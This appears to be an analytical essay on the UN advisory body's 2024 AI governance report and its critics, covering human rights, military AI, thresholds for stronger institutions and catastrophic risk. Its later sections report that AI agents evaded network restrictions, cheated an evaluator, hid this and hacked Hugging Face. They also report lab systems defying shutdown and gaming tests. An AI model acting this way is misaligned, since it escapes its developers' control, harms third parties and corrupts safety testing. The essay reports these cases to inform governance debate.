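### Shared norms and the order of work

Global Partners Digital argued that the report's shift from normative coordination to cooperation was a mistake for anyone who wants accountability, because aligning rules around human rights is central to the UN's mission. It also expected that filling gaps one at a time would do little to strengthen existing initiatives, and that the new bodies might become irrelevant in such a crowded field.

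The UN AI Advisory Body (2023) had originally shared this aim. In a December 2023 press release, it called for closer alignment between international norms and how companies develop and release AI.

The final report still addresses human rights, however. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that, of its five guiding principles, the one on the UN Charter and human rights law had received the strongest support in the consultations. It said its commitment to human rights applied to all seven recommendations, and it wanted the scientific panel to use human rights law as a "compass" for deciding which risks matter. But no recommendation gives a human rights body its own task or asks a government to change a rule, so Global Partners Digital's complaint still applies.

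The advisory body argued that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaties, but its own examples weaken this argument. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, operates without a treaty. Its members review each other's systems, and countries that ignore its recommendations lose standing. The advisory body called this a useful template for AI but recommended no peer review of AI rules. The UN already has a similar process, the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine each other's human rights records, and it could raise AI there. The comparison with money laundering is imperfect, though, because in that case a few rich countries were able to agree on a standard before they pressed others to adopt it.

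Global Partners Digital also objected to the order of the work, because it wanted the UN to be able to monitor risks and harmonise standards before helping more countries obtain AI. This view came from *AI Global Governance*, a draft study by Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) for Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law. They used public documents and a few interviews to judge how 17 existing or proposed institutions affected human rights, including the UN's climate panel, the nuclear inspectors at the IAEA and the vaccine alliance Gavi. They concluded that governments should begin with scientific research, risk monitoring and coordination, and build more agreement before attempting the other functions. They did not call for immediate enforcement.

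Gavi's record helps explain why Canales and colleagues were cautious about access. Gavi has brought vaccines to poorer countries, but critics say its focus on technical solutions and single diseases can disrupt the health systems it is supposed to support. Canales and colleagues wanted any AI body modelled on Gavi to strengthen local governance as well as supply technology, and to give recipients a say in decisions. The advisory body adopted part of this. It named Gavi as a source of lessons for the global fund, wanted civil society on the fund's board, and proposed building safety testing into the shared training centres, but it did not reserve a board seat for the people who would use the computers.

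The drawback of putting monitoring first is that people in poorer countries already use AI systems built by foreign companies, and a government without trained staff or computers can do little monitoring of its own. This supports the advisory body's plan to build monitoring and capacity together. Events have still partly followed the order Global Partners Digital wanted, since the scientific panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, when the fund had only a target. But lack of money explains this better than any change of mind. Governments also left out the standards exchange, which might have harmonised standards.

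Canales and colleagues also urged the UN to assess the likely effects on human rights before creating any new body, and to publish the results. None of the report's seven recommendations includes such an assessment.

### What critics asked for after the interim report

David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, and a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, reviewed the interim report for Tech Policy Press in February 2024. He praised the decision to base AI governance on international law but found it "glaring" that the report never mentioned the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR).

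Kaye was also less sure than Global Partners Digital that countries should align their rules. He asked why matching rules across borders would help if the problem is that a few companies hold too much power. A country might protect its people better with its own rules, and uniform rules might mainly benefit multinational companies by making regulation predictable. The two positions are compatible if human rights law sets a minimum and each country may go further. The advisory body wanted common rules both to protect rights and to lower the cost of doing business, but it did not say which aim should prevail when they conflict.

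Kiden, Stahl, Townsend and colleagues (2024) replied to the interim report in *Responsible AI Governance* on behalf of Responsible AI UK, a British research network. They drew on 13 survey responses and a video call with 20 people. They wanted legally binding norms and less reliance on self-regulation, and cited the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty software showed money missing from local branches, leading courts to convict more than 900 people who ran them. The software was not AI, but the case shows how much harm an institution can cause by trusting a computer over the people it accuses.

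Kiden and colleagues nevertheless thought that states should develop binding rules at home before the UN tried to, because people need a legal system that can give them a remedy. Their position on the timing of enforcement was closer to the advisory body's than their call for binding norms suggests.

| Request | Who made it | What the final report did |
|---|---|---|
| A central role for OHCHR | Kaye | Suggested that OHCHR contribute to the dialogue and the standards work and lend staff to the AI office |
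| Use of the UN's principles on business and human rights | Kaye | Mentioned them in one sentence, as experience the UN could draw on |
| Competition law as a remedy for concentrated power | Kaye | Suggested it as a workshop topic |
| More attention to environmental costs | Kaye; Kiden and colleagues | Held an expert session and noted the lack of standards on energy use, but made no separate recommendation |
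| Accredited seats for non-governmental groups, with the right to chair | Kaye | Offered them part of each dialogue session, with no right to chair |
| Binding norms and less self-regulation | Kiden and colleagues | Criticised voluntary compliance, but proposed nothing binding |
| More ways to govern data than shared "data commons" | Kiden and colleagues | Added data trusts and regulated data marketplaces |
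| Safeguards against conflicts of interest in the scientific body | Kiden and colleagues | Called for independence, but proposed no disclosure rules |

The advisory body mostly met requests that it could satisfy by mentioning a subject or adding it to an agenda, but rarely those that would have given someone a power or a duty. It had a good reason for this on competition law, since national and regional authorities enforce that law and the UN cannot break up a company.

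The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had less excuse for avoiding Kaye's question about which principle should decide when a person's privacy conflicts with a developer's wish to use their data. It answered that its data framework would neither create new rights nor prescribe how existing ones apply internationally, which left the conflict unresolved.

### The focus on civilian uses

The advisory body wrote that the proposed AI office should focus on civilian applications, and none of the report's seven recommendations deals with weapons. Timcke called this omission "a significant error", given how far weapons had advanced on battlefields over the past decade. Timcke also wanted the experts to say more plainly which kinds of AI nobody should develop.

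The advisory body did hold three sessions on peace and security, more than on any other subject. In its risk poll, 75 per cent of respondents were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict, and only damage to the reliability of information worried more of them.

In a separate box, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that "kill decisions should not be automated" and called for clear red lines, including one against relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. It also wanted states to require weapons manufacturers to conduct legal and technical reviews. It reported that 120 states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged governments to finish negotiating one by 2026, as Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked. Timcke's criticism is therefore right about the recommendations but too strong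 for the report as a whole.

The advisory body described AI as "inherently re-purposable", which undermined the reasonable case for treating civilian and military AI separately. It contrasted AI with aviation, where civilian and military uses are easy to tell apart. If the same model can summarise medical records and intelligence reports, experts allowed to study only civilian uses will miss some of its most dangerous ones. The case for separation was that arms control diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons, and that governments might have refused to create a scientific panel that could examine their armed forces.

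A treaty on autonomous weapons would not fill the whole gap either. An army can use AI to recommend targets while an officer gives the order, and such a system might fall outside a ban on weapons that choose targets themselves. The advisory body listed "AI-assisted targeting" among the risks to human dignity. It also suggested that the UN's disarmament office contribute to the policy dialogue on military systems, but the General Assembly ruled this out by limiting both the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses.

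### Company staff among the members

Soon after the final report was released, Zena Assaad, a senior lecturer in engineering at the Australian National University, criticised it in an article for The Conversation, which Asia Times republished. Assaad considered the report a step forward because it treats AI as something governments can regulate, but doubted the value of having company representatives on the advisory body. Assaad wrote that they might bring technical knowledge but might also favour commercial interests.

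Assaad named members from Microsoft, Mozilla, Sony, Collinear AI and OpenAI, and contrasted the body with the UN's climate panel. The list omits the strongest example, James Manyika of Google-Alphabet, who co-chaired the body. Guterres also had other candidates, since the members came from a pool of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

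The climate panel is a better comparison for the scientific panel than for the advisory body, which proposed institutions and did not set out to review the science. Company staff can usefully advise on whether a proposal would work, as long as they do not decide on it alone. They held only a small minority of the advisory body's 39 seats.

The corporate members' influence is hard to detect in the text. The advisory body criticised the concentration of decisions in the technology sector and accused companies of "open-washing", or exaggerating how open their AI models are, but it proposed no binding duties for companies. Corporate members may have wanted that result, but so did many governments, and the body published no record of who argued for what.

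### Does anyone understand AI's inner workings?

Assaad took one sentence in the final report as evidence that the company members had not supplied the expertise that might justify their presence. The advisory body wrote that "no one currently understands all of AI's inner workings" well enough to control its outputs fully or predict its evolution. Assaad called this factually wrong, arguing that engineers understand AI in general well, even though some systems are "black boxes", where people can see the input but not how the system reaches its output.

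The sentence is too broad to describe all AI. The advisory body used an OECD definition that includes even a small statistical model that predicts sales, and an engineer can follow every step of such a model. Elsewhere the body wrote more accurately that "many AI models remain opaque".

But Assaad's own examples do not show much variety. They range from ChatGPT to facial recognition, and both depend on neural networks, which adjust very large sets of internal numbers during training. Engineers know how the training works and can inspect each number, but they cannot tell from this what the numbers do together or why the system gave a particular answer.

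Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network to work out how it produces its answers. They can link some internal patterns to particular concepts, but they have no complete account for large language models. The advisory body's claim therefore holds for the most capable models but is wrong about simpler ones.

A regulator can require tests and monitoring, or ban particular uses, without a full explanation of how such models work. Assaad was right that AI is not too mysterious to govern. The advisory body thought so too, and used the disputed sentence to argue for governance.

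### Language that hides the developers

Assaad objected most strongly to language that treats AI as an agent. In Assaad's view, writing of AI's "evolution" suggests that the technology develops on its own, which gives its designers a convenient scapegoat. *Responsible AI Governance* had warned in 2024 that treating machines as if they had human intentions could mislead the public, and asked for governance frameworks to account for this.

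Assaad made the same complaint about "hallucinations", the common word for false statements that a language model presents as fact. Assaad traced its popularity to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and called it marketing rather than an accepted technical term. That history is wrong, because machine translation researchers had used the word in technical papers before ChatGPT existed.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI became more careful with the word "hallucinations". In December 2023 it wrote of "hallucinations" or confabulations, while in September 2024 it put "confabulations" first and "hallucinations" in brackets. The new term is hardly less human, because psychologists use "confabulation" for people who fill gaps in their memory with invented events. "False output" would avoid describing AI in human terms.

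The charge that the experts let developers escape blame is weaker. Right after the sentence about AI's inner workings, they complained that decision makers are not held accountable for developing, deploying or using systems they do not understand. They also suggested that governments debate whether developers should have to make AI transparent enough for others to trace its effects to someone legally responsible.

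The complaint came up again on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after the scientific panel released its preliminary report. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared the panel's definition of AI with three earlier ones and found that people had gradually disappeared from the definitions.

| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | People design systems to have it |
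| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems have varying levels of it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | People design systems to have it |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems have varying degrees of it |

When Assaad wrote, the UN's definition already omitted the people who set a system's objectives, because the advisory body had used the OECD's 2023 wording. The panel went further and described AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act".

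A definition of AI does not by itself determine who is liable. The EU AI Act's definition also omits "human-defined", yet the Act places duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. Salvaggio is more persuasive on how the panel explained particular harms. The panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. Salvaggio replied that companies had strengthened this habit by training models on people's ratings of their answers, and that executives had then released the models. Unlike the panel's wording, Salvaggio's account points regulators to the training method and the decision to release the models.

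Salvaggio went too far in treating such behaviour as simply engineered. Developers may reward answers that people like without wanting flattery, and they cannot fully explain what their models have learned. But lack of intention does not remove a company's responsibility, because it chose to release a model it could not fully predict. A manufacturer may likewise have to pay for a dangerous fault that it never planned.

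Salvaggio found a line on page 38 of the panel's report that names "design and deployment decisions" as the main causes of harm. But Salvaggio thought much of the rest of the report left out the people who make those decisions and the workers who label training data. The panel mentioned copyright claims by artists and writers only as an obstacle to building AI capacity around the world.

Salvaggio suggested that the panel learn from the UN's climate scientists, who regularly state that human activity causes global warming without being any less scientific. The AI panel could likewise name the kinds of companies and the design choices behind each harm it describes, without recommending any policy. It has until its first comprehensive report, due in 2027, to make that change.

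## The objection that the report was too weak on catastrophic risk

Assaad thought the advisory body had exaggerated when it wrote that nobody understands AI well enough to control it fully. Readers who accept that sentence for the most capable models may instead object that the recommendations were too weak for such an alarming conclusion. "Governing AI for Humanity" recommended reports, meetings, training and a modest fund, and left the power to inspect or stop a dangerous system to an agency that governments might create one day.

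Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control over AI. Such harm could come from people misusing a system that works as intended, or from a system that its developers cannot direct or stop.

### What the advisory body said about extreme risk

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI discussed extreme risk mainly in the closing reflections of its final report. It wrote that some people it consulted expected boundless opportunities, while others feared "division and unemployment, and even extinction". It took neither side, saying that it did not know what the future would bring and had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, based on science.

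The report mentions extinction as a fear that some people expressed, but does not assess how likely it is. Its main list of AI risks, grouped by who or what might be harmed, includes autonomous weapons, the stability of critical infrastructure, and AI's interaction with chemical, biological and nuclear systems. The list has no entry for losing control of an AI system.

The experts expected their judgement to change if the risks became more acute. The agency they outlined could investigate incidents, set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, and coordinate emergency responses.

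The advisory body looked to older technologies for precedents. States restricted chemical weapons in stages, from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. In 1975 biologists accepted limits on gene-splicing that matched the required level of containment to the estimated risk. Those limits in effect prohibited some dangerous experiments that nobody could guarantee to contain. The advisory body thought AI research might one day need a "red line" like the restrictions on human cloning, but it did not recommend one.

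For now, the report favoured a "watching brief", in which distinguished experts would look for signs that governments needed a stronger institution. It suggested that the scientific panel commission research on this for its quarterly digests. That fits badly with the report's first recommendation, which reserves those digests for ways AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals and assigns new risks to occasional reports with no fixed schedule.

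### The survey of 348 experts

The advisory body had some evidence for its near-term focus. In the May 2024 risk poll, 348 experts rated their concern that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" within 18 months, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), first for AI overall, then for 14 kinds of harm. They also said whether they expected AI to advance faster or slower, and described in their own words the trends and vulnerable groups that worried them.

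Overall, 71 per cent of respondents were concerned or very concerned. Half said their concern had grown in the previous three months, and almost nobody said it had fallen. About three-quarters expected technical progress to speed up, and 89 per cent expected people to adopt AI faster.

The table shows the results that the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published for each kind of harm. The last two columns compare average scores for the UN's Western group of states, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, with those for everyone else.

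| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the reliability of information | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
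| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| Wrong information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Environmental harm | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

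The two kinds of harm at the bottom, unintended autonomous actions and unintended interactions, are the closest to a loss of control. The questionnaire's example of the first was "loss of human control over autonomous agents", and its example of the second was sudden market crashes.

The experts may still have thought loss of control important. The question covered only the period up to November 2025, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". It also did not separate how likely a harm was from how bad it would be, and none of the 14 items mentioned mass death. The survey supports giving attention to disinformation and inequality in the short term, but it provides little guidance on how much governments should prepare for a rare disaster.

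Experts from outside the Western group rated unintended autonomous actions 0.34 points higher than Western experts did, one of the widest gaps in the survey. This counts against the idea that only rich countries worry about losing control of AI.

Among respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected some of the biggest surprises by 2025 to come from AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. A serious incident involving agents did occur, but in mid-2026, slightly later than these respondents expected.

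### The argument from lead times

The case for doing more in 2024 has four steps:

1. Severe harm from AI could follow soon after the first clear warning.
2. Governments need years to build an institution that can verify and enforce rules.
3. If they start building only after the warning, the institution may arrive too late.
4. A watching brief may provide the warning, but nobody starts building the institution.

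The advisory body accepted most of these premises. It conceded that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and hard to understand. In its interim report, it had estimated that enforcement and an emergency capacity might take 36 months to set up.

Waiting for a recognised warning is safe only if the time between that warning and severe harm is at least as long as governments need to build the institution. Nobody knows how long the first period would be, but there is some evidence about the second. The scientific panel, which has no powers, published its first report 21 months after governments committed to creating it. The chemical weapons precedent is a stronger argument against waiting, because 94 years passed between the first Hague Convention and the treaty of 1993.

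The advisory body replied that continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue would "ensure that the world is not surprised". Good assessment can give governments earlier warning, but it does not shorten the time they would need to set up an agency. Governments could shorten that time without creating the agency yet, by drafting its founding treaty, agreeing what inspectors would need to see, and testing verification methods with willing companies.

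Gill said at the report's launch that the advisory body wanted someone to study the possibility of an agency, according to ABC News. The report does not include such a study among its seven recommendations. It says only, in its closing reflections, that the scientific panel could commission research.

Even a small chance of catastrophe may justify preparation if it costs little. A full agency would cost far more, and governments might get its design wrong, so the same argument for creating one in 2024 is weaker. The objection is more convincing as a criticism of the lack of preparation than of the decision not to recommend an agency.

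### Reluctant states and unsettled science

The advisory body's most practical reply was that member states had little interest in a new organisation with enforcement powers. This explains why an agency was unlikely but does not settle whether the world needed one. Because the members served in a personal capacity, they could have recommended something that governments would refuse. They could also have asked for preparatory work, which would have required much less from governments.

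The scientific uncertainty is a better reason for caution. If governments had designed an institution around the AI of 2024, it might have focused on the wrong thing. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that the governance problem was moving from AI models to AI agents. Inspectors who tested models one at a time could miss what agents do when they have tools, an internet connection and other agents to work with.

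The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about whether one will happen as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

Whether inspections could work was also in doubt. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI pointed out that nuclear energy depends on particular materials and that states control much of its infrastructure. AI is a much vaguer category, and companies own many of the most powerful systems. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, but the experts expected neither to be true of AI weapons.

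This point is strong for finished models, which people can copy and run in many places, but weaker for training new frontier models. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Inspectors would therefore have far fewer places to visit than the advisory body's comparison suggests. But they would need the consent of both governments, and the United States has rejected any UN control over AI.

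The advisory body's remaining reply was that a scientific panel has to come first. It drew this lesson from the UN's climate panel, whose reports helped governments agree on the problem before they negotiated over what to do. The AI panel has since shown that it can react quickly. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had attacked another company, and the panel published an analysis exactly two months later. The advisory body had recommended occasional reports of this kind on new risks.

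The climate comparison also supports the critics. The advisory body wrote that the world had realised "only belatedly" that climate change needed a comprehensive collective response. Scientific agreement may be necessary for strong action, but governments can have it for many years and still do too little.

### What researchers on advanced AI asked for

Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI have advised the UN at several stages, and not all of them were responding to the final report.

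Saad's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* comments on the December 2023 interim report. Saad wrote the submission with help from the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Jeff Sebo, and discussed it with or received feedback from others, including Toby Ord, who has written a book on existential risk. The interim report still included an emergency capacity with "off-switches", so Saad could not have been responding to the advisory body's later decision to drop that capacity.

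In April 2025, after the final report, Morse and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published their proposal for the design of the scientific panel. They supported the panel's creation and wanted one of its working groups to agree on a definition of risk that covered malicious use, malfunction and loss of control. The group would also propose thresholds for evaluating AI's capabilities and risks, and learn from how other industries manage danger.

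The proposal for a working group on thresholds was an implicit criticism of the final report. The advisory body had named possible thresholds for stronger action without saying how anyone would measure them, and the working group would have filled that gap.

Yoshua Bengio has spoken about catastrophic risk mainly as a scientist and as co-chair of the UN panel. The United Nations reported that, when the panel released its preliminary report, he said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". He was assessing AI in 2026, not the choices the advisory body made in 2024.

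Timcke, Global Partners Digital and Assaad responded directly to the final report, and Timcke's response comes closest to this objection. Timcke asked for clearer limits on what anyone may develop, but was mainly concerned with inequality. The argument about lead times therefore has to be judged on its premises, most of which come from the advisory body.

### Systems that humans cannot control or contain

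The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI suggested three developments that might justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". Each can be checked against the events of 2026.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory experiments, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

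The panel also reported that leading systems were getting better at recognising when they were being tested, and at producing misleading results that would favour their continued operation. This weakens testing as developers' main method for deciding whether a system is safe, because a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised it as one.

Three weeks later OpenAI disclosed a case outside the laboratory. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the case developed between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's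 systems. People had set the tasks but did not direct the individual steps.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes most of the activity to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI at first treated the case mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had solved hard tasks by resorting to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods that conflicted with what people wanted from them. It called the intrusion the most severe such activity it had found from its models.

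The OpenAI case is more serious than a break-in by agents that a company had connected to the internet by mistake, because OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions and tried to hide that they had cheated. A break-in made possible by human error would be weaker evidence of AI that nobody can contain.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two interpretations of the OpenAI incident. The more ordinary one is that the company neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If the more serious interpretation is right, better network security will help only until agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

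Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, rejected the language of rogue agents. They argued that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it. They wanted investigators to examine the environment the company placed the model in and the decisions its managers made. Salvaggio had made a similar complaint about the panel's July report.

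Their argument matters for liability, but it does not remove the case for a stronger institution. If managers chose to run a dangerous test with inadequate safeguards, an inspector might have stopped them. Outside supervision is therefore more useful if corporate negligence is the explanation, because a regulator can change how a company runs its tests more easily than what a model has learned.

Whether the first threshold has been met depends on how strictly one reads it. The advisory body wrote only of the "prospect" of uncontrollable or uncontainable systems. On an ordinary reading, the panel's findings meet that test, because developers are building more capable agents without reliable methods of controlling them. A stricter test would require a system that people had tried and failed to stop. The OpenAI incident does not meet it, since the activity was halted and the immediate damage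 was limited. But the panel warned that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

### Systems that nobody can trace

The second threshold was the deployment of AI systems that nobody can trace to a person, a company or a state. The Hugging Face attack briefly came close to this. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

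The case does not meet the threshold. Investigators could connect the agents to OpenAI, and the company had not deployed the main model involved. A delay in finding the source is also different from being unable to find it. But even a short delay could be dangerous if the victim were a power company or a hospital, or if a government suspected a hostile state.

OpenAI acknowledged what its models had done, but an attack would be harder to trace if a developer kept quiet, or if someone ran a copied model on rented computers under a false name. An agency could make tracing easier by requiring companies to record what their agents do and to report serious incidents. The advisory body had proposed only that governments share such information voluntarily.

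The threshold's wording also leaves a gap because it refers to deployed systems, while OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and testing. The 1975 limits on gene-splicing are a better model, since they applied to laboratory experiments and became stricter as the estimated risk rose. The advisory body's report mentions this precedent but does not apply it to the thresholds.

### Signs of superintelligence

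The advisory body wrote in 2024 that existing AI systems showed no signs of superintelligence. It did not define the term, which usually means AI that is far better than the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. Without an agreed definition or test, two governments could disagree about whether the same model was superintelligent.

The scientific panel's figures show very fast progress. At the launch of the preliminary report, Maria Ressa cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for AI. The best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months, according to the United Nations transcript. The report also cites a study of how long software tasks can get before leading AI systems fail, measured by the time a person would need to do them. That length has been doubling every four to seven months, or growing roughly three- to eightfold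 a year.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also listed weaknesses that left AI systems some way short of surpassing humans at nearly everything. The systems were still unreliable, worked worse in some languages than in others, and had trouble with factual accuracy, physical tasks and complex projects with many steps.

These findings were already becoming outdated when the panel published them, because its figures ended in May. The panel expected agents to take on software tasks that would take a programmer days or weeks. By the end of the year, the strongest models often completed tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The panel also noted that developers were using AI to help develop AI, which could speed up progress further.

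The advisory body's 2024 assurance therefore cannot settle the question for the models of late 2026. Progress has been fast enough to count as an "indication" on a loose reading, though the remaining weaknesses count against it on a strict one. The advisory body wanted this threshold to trigger action before superintelligence arrived, which requires measurable signs that governments accept in advance. Neither the advisory body nor the governments that created the panel specified such signs.

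### Dangers that the thresholds leave out

The three thresholds concern an AI system's properties or whether anyone can trace it, and none covers a system that does what a criminal or terrorist asks. Yet 72 per cent of the experts in the 2024 survey were concerned or very concerned about malicious use by non-state actors, 30 percentage points more than for unintended autonomous actions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that advanced AI might allow novices to cause harm through cyberattacks, biotechnology or financial manipulation. If someone used an obedient model to make a biological weapon, the result could be catastrophic without meeting any of the advisory body's thresholds, because the model would be under control, might be easy to trace, and would not need to be superintelligent.

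The panel also warned that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. This danger would come from AI that does what its owners want.

The advisory body offered its thresholds as examples, so governments could add others. It also wrote that a stronger institution might become necessary if risks grew more serious and more concentrated. But a country that opposed an agency could point out that a particular cause for alarm was not on the list. A threshold for misuse could be fairly concrete, such as evidence that a widely available model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

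### Who could declare a threshold met

The advisory body left the decision to begin a formal process to member states and did not name an official or committee to tell them when a threshold had been met. It wanted an early session of the policy dialogue, supported by the proposed AI office, to discuss risk thresholds and safety frameworks in different countries.

The scientific panel has the expertise to make such a judgement, but its members have been careful not to tell governments what to do. On 1 July 2026 a journalist from Al Jazeera asked the co-chairs why they had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and that doing so would politicise the panel and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence, according to the UN transcript.

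This is a good reason for the panel not to recommend an agency. Governments have not yet agreed on a threshold, but if they did, it would be a weaker reason for the panel not to report that the threshold had been met. A scientific body can report that a river has passed its flood level without deciding whether people should leave their homes.

The panel came close to such a finding in September, when it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's term for threats that states must meet together. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but recommended none of them. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it could not examine an uncontrollable system that an army was developing.

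Ressa told the journalists in July that governments would do the prescribing at the Global Dialogue the following week. The rules of the dialogue gave them little opportunity to do so, because the first session was to produce only a co-chairs' summary. That session ended two weeks before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That is ten months after the disclosure. The advisory body had asked for two meetings a year, which would have given governments an earlier chance to discuss the incident.

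American authorities moved faster. Nguyen and colleagues reported that by early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the case. Unlike the UN panel, these bodies can demand documents, but they answer to American voters and apply American law. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI pointed out that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

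The UN General Assembly could ask the panel to define measurable thresholds and report when AI systems meet them. It could do this in the session that opens in 2027, when it decides whether the panel and the dialogue should continue.

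## The defence that the report was a sound minimum

Defenders of "Governing AI for Humanity" can accept much of the criticism. The scientific panel has no powers, the dialogue binds nobody and the global fund has only a target. They reply that governments with opposed interests would not have agreed to more in 2024, and that a small start was better than none.

This defence depends on the idea of a minimal consensus, the strongest set of measures that parties with opposed interests will all accept. Suppose one government wants inspectors, a yearly scientific report and a fund. A second accepts the report and the fund but refuses inspectors. A third accepts only the report, provided it leaves out military AI. The minimal consensus is then a yearly scientific report on civilian AI, much less than the first government wanted but more than any of them had before.

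Critics use "lowest common denominator" to mean a text that everyone accepts because it requires nobody to do anything new. The three governments could have produced such a text by declaring only that science matters. An agreement is a minimal consensus only if it produces something that would not otherwise exist and the parties would have refused anything stronger.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did not describe its own report as a minimum. It wrote in its conclusion that it had hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and had "resolved to do both". Agreement among 39 individuals also could not show what 193 governments would accept.

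### Who praised the report

Much of the early praise came from people who had commissioned the report or helped write it. In a video message on the day of publication, Guterres said he fully supported the recommendations, according to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. He had appointed the experts, and the AI office they proposed would report to him. He also called the report a milestone rather than the end of the journey, and urged governments to be bold.

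Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was not a member of the advisory body. At a UN event that weekend, he called it a "minor miracle" that the experts had completed the report, given how complex and changeable the technology is, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*. He was praising them for finishing, which is little evidence that they recommended the right things. He also named loss of control as the biggest challenge in governing AI, which the seven recommendations barely address.

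Ian Bremmer, the political analyst who founded GZERO Media, chaired the event. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* disclosed that he had also been one of the advisory body's two rapporteurs. GZERO names seven participants, five of whom had been members of the body: Bremmer, Carme Artigas, James Manyika, Alondra Nelson and Vilas Dhar. The other two were Türk and the chief technology officer of the Chinese company Alibaba.

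The members gave different reasons for not recommending an agency. Artigas said at the event that existing frameworks were enough for what the group wanted to achieve. If so, an agency would be unnecessary even if every government wanted one. Amandeep Gill said only that the world did not need one for now. The reason given in the report itself was governments' lack of appetite for an agency, and only this reason supports the claim that the report was the most governments would accept.

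An entry in the OECD's policy database, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), describes the report as widely praised internationally, citing more than 275 news items around the launch and four opinion articles. The entry is poor evidence of independent approval. Members of the advisory body wrote all four articles, and a count of news items includes hostile as well as friendly coverage. The entry also repeats whole phrases from the UN's press release for the report.

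### What companies said

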